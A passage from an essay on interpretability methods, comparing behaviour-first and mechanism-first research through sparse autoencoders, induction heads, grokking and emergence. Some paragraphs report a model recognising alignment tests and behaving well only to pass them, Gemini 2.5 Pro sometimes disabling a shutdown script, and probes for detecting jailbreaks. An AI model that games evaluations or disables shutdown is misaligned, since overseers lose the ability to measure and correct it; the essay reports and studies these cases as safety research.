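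Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried to separate beliefs from decisions using behaviour alone. They used 500 cases in each of three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and gave models 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision with stated payoffs, with the same choice worded in several ways. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not is worth taking when the probability of disease is above a third. The same threshold applies to ordering a test when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

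Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. It predicted them well for the most capable models, and adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the choice was worded as a bet. A number that stays the same when the payoffs change looks more like belief than acceptance, although these payoffs existed only in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder do not try to settle whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state, but they argue that their method can specify precisely what mechanistic researchers should look for.

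Their results also complicate the idea that a behaviour belongs to the whole model. They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which chain of reasoning the model had happened to write. A tendency can therefore belong partly to the weights and partly to a particular conversation.

### Strange prompts, prompting methods and benchmark scores

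In 2022, Daras and Dimakis suggested that the image generator DALL·E 2 had a hidden vocabulary of nonsense words, each of which reliably produced a certain kind of picture. Others disputed this. If the vocabulary was real, it fits Holtzman and colleagues' definition of a behaviour, but it would have very little value under their formula. A rule about prompts that make up one in a thousand messages can never be worth more than about 0.011 bits per output. The same limit would apply to an equally rare prompt that made a chatbot give dangerous instructions, because bits measure how much a rule helps prediction, not how much harm the behaviour does.

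A response to a strange prompt may come from a general process learned in training. When GPT-4 could not decode one message with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, an extreme case of the preference for common text. Strange prompts are also part of a chatbot's environment, because some people deliberately try to get past its safeguards. A response to a strange prompt therefore seems worth calling a behaviour if it reveals something about ordinary replies, or if someone is likely to send the prompt. Until somebody has shown either, the response is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues call a mere stimulus response.

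Rare responses to ordinary prompts are easier to accept as behaviour but harder to find. Testers often make a model choose the most probable token at every step so that it gives the same answer each time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that a dangerous but improbable response may never appear in such tests, even though users would sometimes see it.

Capabilities raise a different difficulty because they can depend on the prompt. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that strong models decode shift ciphers significantly better when the prompt leads them to work step by step. GPT-4's 2% therefore does not show that it cannot decode a shift of 2. McCoy and colleagues point out that showing a model is unable to do a task would require it to fail under every way of prompting, and they claim only that some tasks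 are harder than others when the prompting is the same.

A behaviour of a language model can be defined as a regularity in how the model responds to its situation, which includes the prompt. A model can then have two behaviours on the same cipher task, usually failing when asked directly and often succeeding when led through the steps. If the model writes out the steps, they become input for what it writes next, so part of the computation passes through the text, whereas a model that answers at once has to do the whole computation in its activations. A researcher who looked for "the cipher circuit" without specifying the prompt might therefore combine evidence about two different processes.

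A benchmark score describes even less of a model's behaviour. Averaged over all 25 shifts, GPT-4's accuracy would be roughly 10%, which doesn't match its accuracy on any single shift. Another model might score 10% by succeeding at random on one message in ten, and the mechanisms behind the two scores would probably have little in common. Holtzman and colleagues compare inferring mechanisms from such scores to working out a bicycle's gears from data on its performance.

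They also doubt that benchmarks can reveal a behaviour nobody has noticed. Researchers looked at what GPT-2 wrote and discovered that it would summarise an article if "TL;DR" followed it. They measured how well it summarised only afterwards. Scores can still help researchers decide where to look. If a model does far better on one of two tests that seem to need the same skill, the next step is to read its answers to both.

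## The case for starting from the inside of a network

The closest thing to Buzsáki's programme in interpretability began with networks that classify images. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, compared it to the microscope, which let Robert Hooke see cells long before biologists had a theory of them. They proposed to study a network neuron by neuron and weight by weight, for thousands of hours if necessary, and see what turned up. They made three claims, which they described as speculative:

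- Features are the basic units of a network, and each corresponds to a direction in activation space.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their best evidence for the first two claims concerns curve detectors, a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Each responds to curves at a particular angle, much as Hubel and Wiesel's cells respond to lines. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one of these neurons, the activity passed to the next neuron in the family. The weights were also consistent with curve detection. Each detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and its positive weights form the shape of the curve. The researchers then set the weights by hand according to this account, and got neurons that behaved much like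 the originals. That last test, which nobody could run on a cat, makes it much less likely that the curve detectors are a misleading correlation of the kind Jonas and Kording found in their transistors.

The third claim had less support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image classifiers, and called this evidence "anecdotal". If the claim is false, researchers who understand one model may have to start almost from scratch on the next.

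Unlike the curve detectors, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons like this one make circuits hard to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight could stand for any of 25 connections between meanings. In one case that Olah and colleagues traced, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

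### Finding features without a list

Superposition works only if most features are inactive most of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives this as the reason for using sparse autoencoders, since a handful of directions should then be enough to rebuild any one activation vector. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activation vector $x$ as

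$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is (never less than zero), and $b$ is a constant. In the version that Anthropic used in 2023, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using a lot of feature activity to make them.

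Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With $b = 0$, the autoencoder can rebuild the activation vector (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total of 7, or from 5 units of the third. The penalty is lower for the third direction, so training favours it. This choice is correct if the model has a feature in that direction, and wrong if two unrelated features happened to be active together. Researchers don't have to supply a list of features, but the training does assume something about what features are like.

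*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model and broke its 512 MLP neurons down into 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responded similarly. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a closely matching feature, which gives Olah's third claim some support.

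One of the researchers then rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed fairly clear. The features also preserved 79% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. These results show that the features are easier to describe than neurons, but not that the dictionary is complete or that it divides the model's activity as the model does.

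Hopes were high at this point. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". The following year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Its three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, according to ckodser's summary, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) highlighted separate features for sycophantic and sarcastic praise. Other features concerned security flaws in code, deception and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these, since a model may have a feature for lying without producing lies. Such a feature gives researchers a reason to test for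 the behaviour, but doesn't establish that it occurs.

### Three arguments for looking inside first

The first argument is that nobody can list all of a model's behaviours in advance. Bricken and colleagues complained that many approaches look only for what researchers already expect. One of their surprises involved base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, but the larger dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that contain ordinary text when decoded. The digit feature also made the model less likely to predict another digit, which makes sense because two digits in a row would usually have formed a single token. A behavioural tester could easily have measured this small regularity, but would have had little reason to look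 for it.

The example supports the argument, but researchers can also be surprised without looking inside a network. People discovered GPT-2's "TL;DR" summaries by reading its output. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. Sparse autoencoders helped, but Sam Marks, one of the researchers, later acknowledged that searching the model's training data by meaning was a good alternative.

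Another argument is that outputs can mislead people about their causes. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. The rate in ordinary use may differ, since the subtraction only partly removed the recognition and might have changed other things. But the increase was good evidence that the 0% result was not a reliable measure of the model's alignment.

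Explaining misleading outputs does not always require internal methods, however. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied. Changing the prompt was enough because it could distinguish confusion from self-preservation. With Claude, the researchers would have needed a test that the model did not recognise as one, which is harder to write.

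The remaining argument is that researchers can record and alter every neuron in an artificial network, as Anthropic pointed out, which neuroscientists cannot do with a whole human brain. This access makes experiments easier, but Jonas and Kording had the same access to the chip they studied and still had to work out which experiments to run.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers compared ordinary linear probes, which can use every number in the activation vector, with probes that could use only one or a few autoencoder features. They expected the restricted probes to do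 better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

The opposite happened. Each probe's score measures how reliably it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on 3,850 prompts from unfamiliar datasets, some with new jailbreaks. A probe on a single feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

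Part of the trouble was that the autoencoder lost information, apparently details that hardly matter in familiar cases but matter more in new ones. When the researchers trained linear probes on its reconstruction of the activations, the score fell by about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues also suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not help.

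The autoencoders also helped the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so one of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks. The team corrected the flaw before making its comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. The team still decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

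Other groups reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes under difficult conditions and found that adding autoencoders to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets, the task for which autoencoders had seemed most useful. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

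The 2026 conference paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested the dictionaries more directly, on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Activations in real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result means that reproducing activations accurately is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right units.

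### Replies to the negative results

Marks accepted that some of this evidence counted against sparse autoencoders, but thought the comparison with probes was a poor test. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work better on new data, because a classifier that depends on fewer concepts does not necessarily generalise better. He preferred tests in which people use their understanding of the features.

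Marks gave an example from his own research. A classifier had learned to guess people's professions from their biographies, but it relied partly on gender. The researchers inspected the features it used and removed those related to gender, even though gender predicted profession perfectly in all the data they had. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks took this to mean that the task had been easier than he thought. He still expects removing features to help with problems that have no such shortcut.

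A reader who joined the exchange with Marks raised an objection similar to Buzsáki's. The DeepMind team had started with a human concept, harmful intent, and looked for it in the model. If the model uses a slightly different concept, an autoencoder that found the model's version would do worse than a probe trained on human labels, even though it described the model more accurately. The reader suggested predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a fairer test of whether autoencoders find the model's own concepts, and it would use the model's behaviour as the standard.

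The DeepMind team answered that people do need to detect harmful intent, so a tool that fails at it is less useful, whatever the reason for the failure. Both sides have a point because they are judging the autoencoders for different purposes. The probe results are strong evidence about which tool to use for monitoring requests but weaker evidence about whether the features are real, and the artificial data is more relevant to that second question.

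### Representation engineering

Some researchers look inside models without trying to take them apart. Andy Zou and colleagues called their approach "top-down" in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They start with a concept such as honesty, and give a model pairs of prompts that differ in it, for instance by telling the model to act honestly or dishonestly. They record the activations for each prompt and look for a direction that captures the differences. The simplest version subtracts one average from the other:

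$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{x}_{\text{dishonest}}.$$

Researchers can then measure how far new activations lie along $v$, or add $v$ to the activations to steer the model.

Zou and colleagues borrowed a contrast that David Barack and John Krakauer had drawn in 2021 between two views of how brains produce thought. The Sherringtonian view explains thought by specific neurons and the signals they pass along their connections, and the Hopfieldian view by the states of whole populations of neurons and how those states change. Barack and Krakauer favoured the Hopfieldian view. Zou and colleagues matched circuits research to the first view and their own work to the second.

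The match is only partial. Sparse autoencoders also look for directions that run across many neurons, and the circuits programme had defined features as directions from the start. The clearer difference is that an autoencoder finds features for people to label, whereas Zou and colleagues choose a label and look for its direction. Choosing the label first raises Buzsáki's worry about greed again. The direction reflects whatever differs between the two sets of prompts, which might be honesty or might be the tone of an honest person. Steering can show that the direction changes the model's answers, but behavioural tests have to establish whether it changes their honesty.

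### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations from few features. In hindsight, the team could not tell how much a slightly better reconstruction mattered. It also noted that, despite years of effort by the field, autoencoders had not reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests more than simple steering had.

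The team now recommends starting from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model and reading its reasoning, and moving on to complicated ones only when those fail. A proxy can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that scores well because the lies in the test come with explicit admissions, but that would miss more careful deception.

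A researcher may still explore an interesting setting without a proxy task if she sets a time limit. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. When the time is up, she should show that her findings help with some task, even one chosen afterwards. The team still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a suitable dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

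This approach is behaviour-first in some respects. The shutdown investigation began with a puzzling behaviour and ended without anyone examining the model's internals. Proxy tasks also check claims made with an interpretability method against results from outside it. But unlike Krakauer and colleagues, the team does not ask researchers to describe a behaviour in detail before they look inside, and its exploratory projects can start from the internals. The team cares mainly about usefulness, so it would accept a probe that worked even if nobody could explain why. Krakauer and colleagues would probably regard that as another intervention without understanding.

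One critic argued that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of theories they had not yet invented. The team concedes that basic science may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They expect basic science to attract too many people anyway, because researchers enjoy it. A long-standing sceptic complained, on the contrary, that the ambitious programme's failure had been foreseeable for years and that the field had deferred too much to its leading figures.

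Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a similar way but is guided more by curiosity. It starts with an odd behaviour or a broad question, such as what a chatbot's assistant persona is, and tries features, probes and steering until it finds an explanation. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The DeepMind team considers his group unusually successful at this but doubts that most researchers should copy the approach.

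## Sudden changes in training as starting points

A researcher looking for a behaviour to explain can also watch a model while it trains. Most measures of a language model improve gradually, but occasionally a model gets much better at something within a short stretch of training. If the researcher has saved copies along the way, she can compare one from just before the change with one from just after. Because she knows when the change happened and what improved, she knows when to look inside the model and has some idea of what to look for.

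### Induction heads

In 2019 Al-Rfou and colleagues observed transformers copying from earlier in a passage, which let the models handle names that were new to them. In 2020 Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could learn a task, such as translating English into French, from a few examples in its prompt. This few-shot learning is one form of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights.

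A likely explanation for both is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 while analysing two-layer, attention-only transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a model is reading a story about the Dursleys, a name split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The full name has appeared once, and the model has now reached "urs" again.

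1. The earlier head has copied information about each token into the position after it. The stream at the first "leys" therefore contains the information that "urs" came just before.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head compares the current token with what the earlier head left at each position. The best match is at the first "leys", so that position gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies "leys" from there, which makes "leys" more likely as the next token.

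The circuit normally needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. It works for any tokens, including random ones. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by giving models the same random sequence twice in a row and checking which heads attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and raised that token's probability.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct token. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means the correct 500th token typically gets about one and a half times the probability of the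 correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

The models' mistakes also fitted the explanation. During this window, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

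Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with previous tokens in a single layer. One-layer models now showed the sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them and only about 15 saved copies of each to compare. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found induction heads that also did more abstract things, such as matching words across English, French and German, but these were selected examples. They also offered a rival explanation, that models learn at this point in training to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

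Holtzman and colleagues give this history as their main example of behaviour leading to mechanism, and they are partly right. But Elhage and colleagues found the heads by analysing the weights of small models. Researchers noticed the sudden improvement later, and it gave them a reason to connect the heads with an ability they already knew about.

### Two kinds of in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* noted that in-context learning could mean either few-shot learning or lower loss later in a text. The paper used the second meaning because that one was more general, and expected the two to be correlated on average.

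*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads that carry information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital, and insert the average into a prompt whose examples have scrambled answers. If this makes the correct answer more likely, the head carries information about the task.

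*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. The two groups overlapped little, but heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other. Earlier ablations of induction heads had therefore probably removed some function-vector heads too. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt it a lot.

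On the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore came from using one name for two behaviours. This is good evidence that understanding a circuit can depend on studying behaviour first, because further study of the induction circuit could not have settled what it explained until someone distinguished the two behaviours. However, discovering the circuit did not require that behavioural work.

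Induction heads may still help few-shot learning develop. In the models Yin and Steinhardt tracked during training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began rising when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but none of the final induction heads began as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help function-vector heads develop. To test this, researchers would have to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still appeared.

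Other tasks depend on induction heads more directly. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating these heads reduced two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance at predicting artificial sequences. The ablation also made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse at the task, but it stayed above chance.

Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can also fade with further training. A researcher who examined only the finished model might conclude that it never had the ability.

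### Grokking

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers could learn an arithmetic task in two stages. A network first got all its training examples right but did badly on examples it had not seen. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen examples rose sharply. The researchers called this grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking using modular addition, in which one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Clocks do this with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The researchers used 113 instead and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all the training pairs right, but took about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, to do well on the rest.

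The finished network adds by rotation. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$, where $k$ is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on the number helix, and a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network represents the angles by their sines and cosines, so it combines them using the identities

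$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b,$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b.$$

It then compares the result with every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a + \theta_b)\sin\theta_c.$$

This equals 1 when $c$ is correct and is smaller otherwise.

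For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. On the circle with $k = 14$, each step of 1 covers 14/113 of a turn. Ignoring complete turns, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 50 is at 22/113. These add up to 66/113, the position of 37. But 45 is at 65/113, so this circle hardly distinguishes it from 37. The network gets a clearer separation by adding up the results from five circles. If the circles count equally, which is only roughly true of the network, the scores are as follows.

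| Possible answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, and keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%. However, *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that other networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task.

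Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look back over training. Restricted loss measures how well the network would do with only those frequencies. Excluded loss measures how well it would do on its training pairs without them, which shows how much it still relies on memorised answers. The two measures divided training into three phases:

- Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400): the network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
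- Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400): excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually switching to rotation. Its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat.
- Clean-up (epochs 9,400 to 14,000): the network shed its memorised answers, and its performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved.

The switch probably happened because of weight decay, a training setting that keeps pushing the weights towards zero. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

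Researchers discovered the behaviour first, and it gave them a reason to examine a network in the middle of training. But from test scores alone, they would conclude that the network found the rule at around epoch 10,000, when it had been building the circuit for thousands of epochs. The internal measures deserve more weight in judging when the network began to learn the rule, although test scores were the better guide to whether it could answer new sums correctly at epoch 5,000.

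It also helped that researchers already knew what modular addition was and why a rotation would perform it, because this let them interpret the circles. Marr would have recognised this knowledge as a computational theory, though it came from mathematics rather than from experiments on the network's behaviour.

### Attention to syntax

BERT is a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. By 2019, researchers had found that some of its attention heads connect words that are grammatically related. In "builds ugly nests", for instance, one head might connect "nests" with "ugly" and another might connect "nests" with "builds". The researchers did not know whether BERT needed these connections or had formed them as a side effect of training.

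In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models from scratch. The loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. At the start of the fall, attention to grammatically related words rose abruptly. Shortly afterwards, the models began to improve quickly on BLiMP, a test of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one.

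This order suggested that the attention pattern made the grammatical ability possible. To test the idea, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three training runs of each kind.

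| Attention to related words | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout reduced grammatical accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical capabilities, but a model without it still scored 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it evidently learned some grammar in another way. The penalty may also have harmed the model by making it difficult to use nearby words for other purposes. Promoting the pattern did not improve grammar, so the models seem to benefit from it only up to a point.

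The last row of the table suggests that the pattern competes with another way of predicting words. Briefly suppressing the pattern slightly lowered the loss, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the suppression lasted past about 6,000 steps, when the alternative took hold, the abrupt rise in grammatical attention was weaker, and with even longer suppression it did not appear.

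By intervening during training, Chen and colleagues could test whether a model needed the pattern in order to learn. Ablating a finished model cannot test this. A component might be useful early in training and later become redundant, but removing it could still cause damage if the rest of the network had adapted to its presence.

BERT's attention pattern formed before its grammatical ability, but this order in training does not show that researchers should study mechanisms first. The order of discovery does favour the mechanism-first side, because researchers found the pattern before they knew about the sudden change. However, they could recognise the pattern only because linguists had already worked out which words in a sentence depend on which, and they needed a test of grammar to find out what the pattern contributed.

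### Are the jumps real?

A sudden change in measured performance is a useful clue only if something in the model also changed suddenly. The best-known doubts about this involve jumps between models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

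Suppose models of increasing size add numbers whose sums have ten digits. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole sum right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per digit | Accuracy on whole sums |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), Schaeffer's team found that the apparent jump in models' addition performance became gradual when they scored the models by how many digits they got right.

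The jump in the right-hand column still matters to someone who needs correct sums, but it doesn't imply that a new circuit suddenly formed. A researcher looking for one by comparing the 80% and 90% models might find only slightly better versions of the same components.

Several replies argue that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss falls to a certain level, even on continuous measures. It also objected to one smooth measure, the probability of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model gives 10% to each of four options and the rest to irrelevant text, and a larger model gives 25% to each. The probability of the correct option has more than doubled, but neither model gives it a higher probability than the other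 options. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also reported that discontinuities remain in some tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks.

The objection is weaker for changes during training. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by loss, which is continuous, and also saw a bump in the overall training loss. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the loss on unseen pairs also dropped suddenly. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with continuous metrics and found the same abrupt changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of small models, including the length of the words they produce. Breaks in several measures at once would be unlikely if the choice of metric were responsible.

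*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) goes further and argues that the only real way to tell whether a model has gained a new capability is to look at its internal representations. This is too strong, because correct answers to sums that a network has never seen are already good evidence of a new capability. Internal evidence is more useful for finding out how the capability arose. In the grokking case, it showed that a long period of gradual internal change came before the sudden improvement on a continuous measure. Plotting the test results differently would not have revealed this. Conversely, if a model suddenly gains several abilities at slightly different times, its average loss may fall smoothly, and a researcher waiting for a visible jump would miss them all.

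Internal measures would be even more valuable if researchers could use them to predict a change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list forecasting a model's behaviour as a possible safety use of research on training. Nanda and colleagues' two measures could not have done this, because they rely on frequencies identified in the finished network, and the researchers say they cannot predict when a jump will happen. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, came closer to such a forecast. They analysed how an induction head forms in a modified transformer on a minimal task, and found that the time it takes grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make the head take about four times as long to appear. Nobody has a comparable rule for when a large language model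 will acquire a dangerous ability.

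## How language models recall facts: from question answering to internal location

Research on how language models recall facts has moved between behaviour and mechanism several times since 2019. Researchers first studied behaviour by asking which facts a model could supply, and later asked where in the network those facts might be located.

### Filling in the blanks

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested models on facts consisting of a subject (Dante), a relation ("born in") and an object (Florence). It turned each fact into a sentence with the object missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing the fact if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The larger version of BERT did best overall.

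| Source | Kind of fact | Number of facts | BERT-large correct | Always guessing the most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Births and deaths | 5,527 | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| T-REx | 41 relations, such as "capital of" | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% |
| ConceptNet | Common sense, such as "Ravens can fly" | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| SQuAD | Quiz-like questions | 305 | 17.4% | Not reported |

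On T-REx, a system that extracted facts directly from the relevant Wikipedia sentences scored 33.8%, and BERT did almost as well. But guessing the most common answers scored 22.0%, so some of BERT's success may come from favouring common answers. BERT was also more accurate on relations where each subject had one object and each object one subject (74.5%) than on those where both could have several (24.3%).

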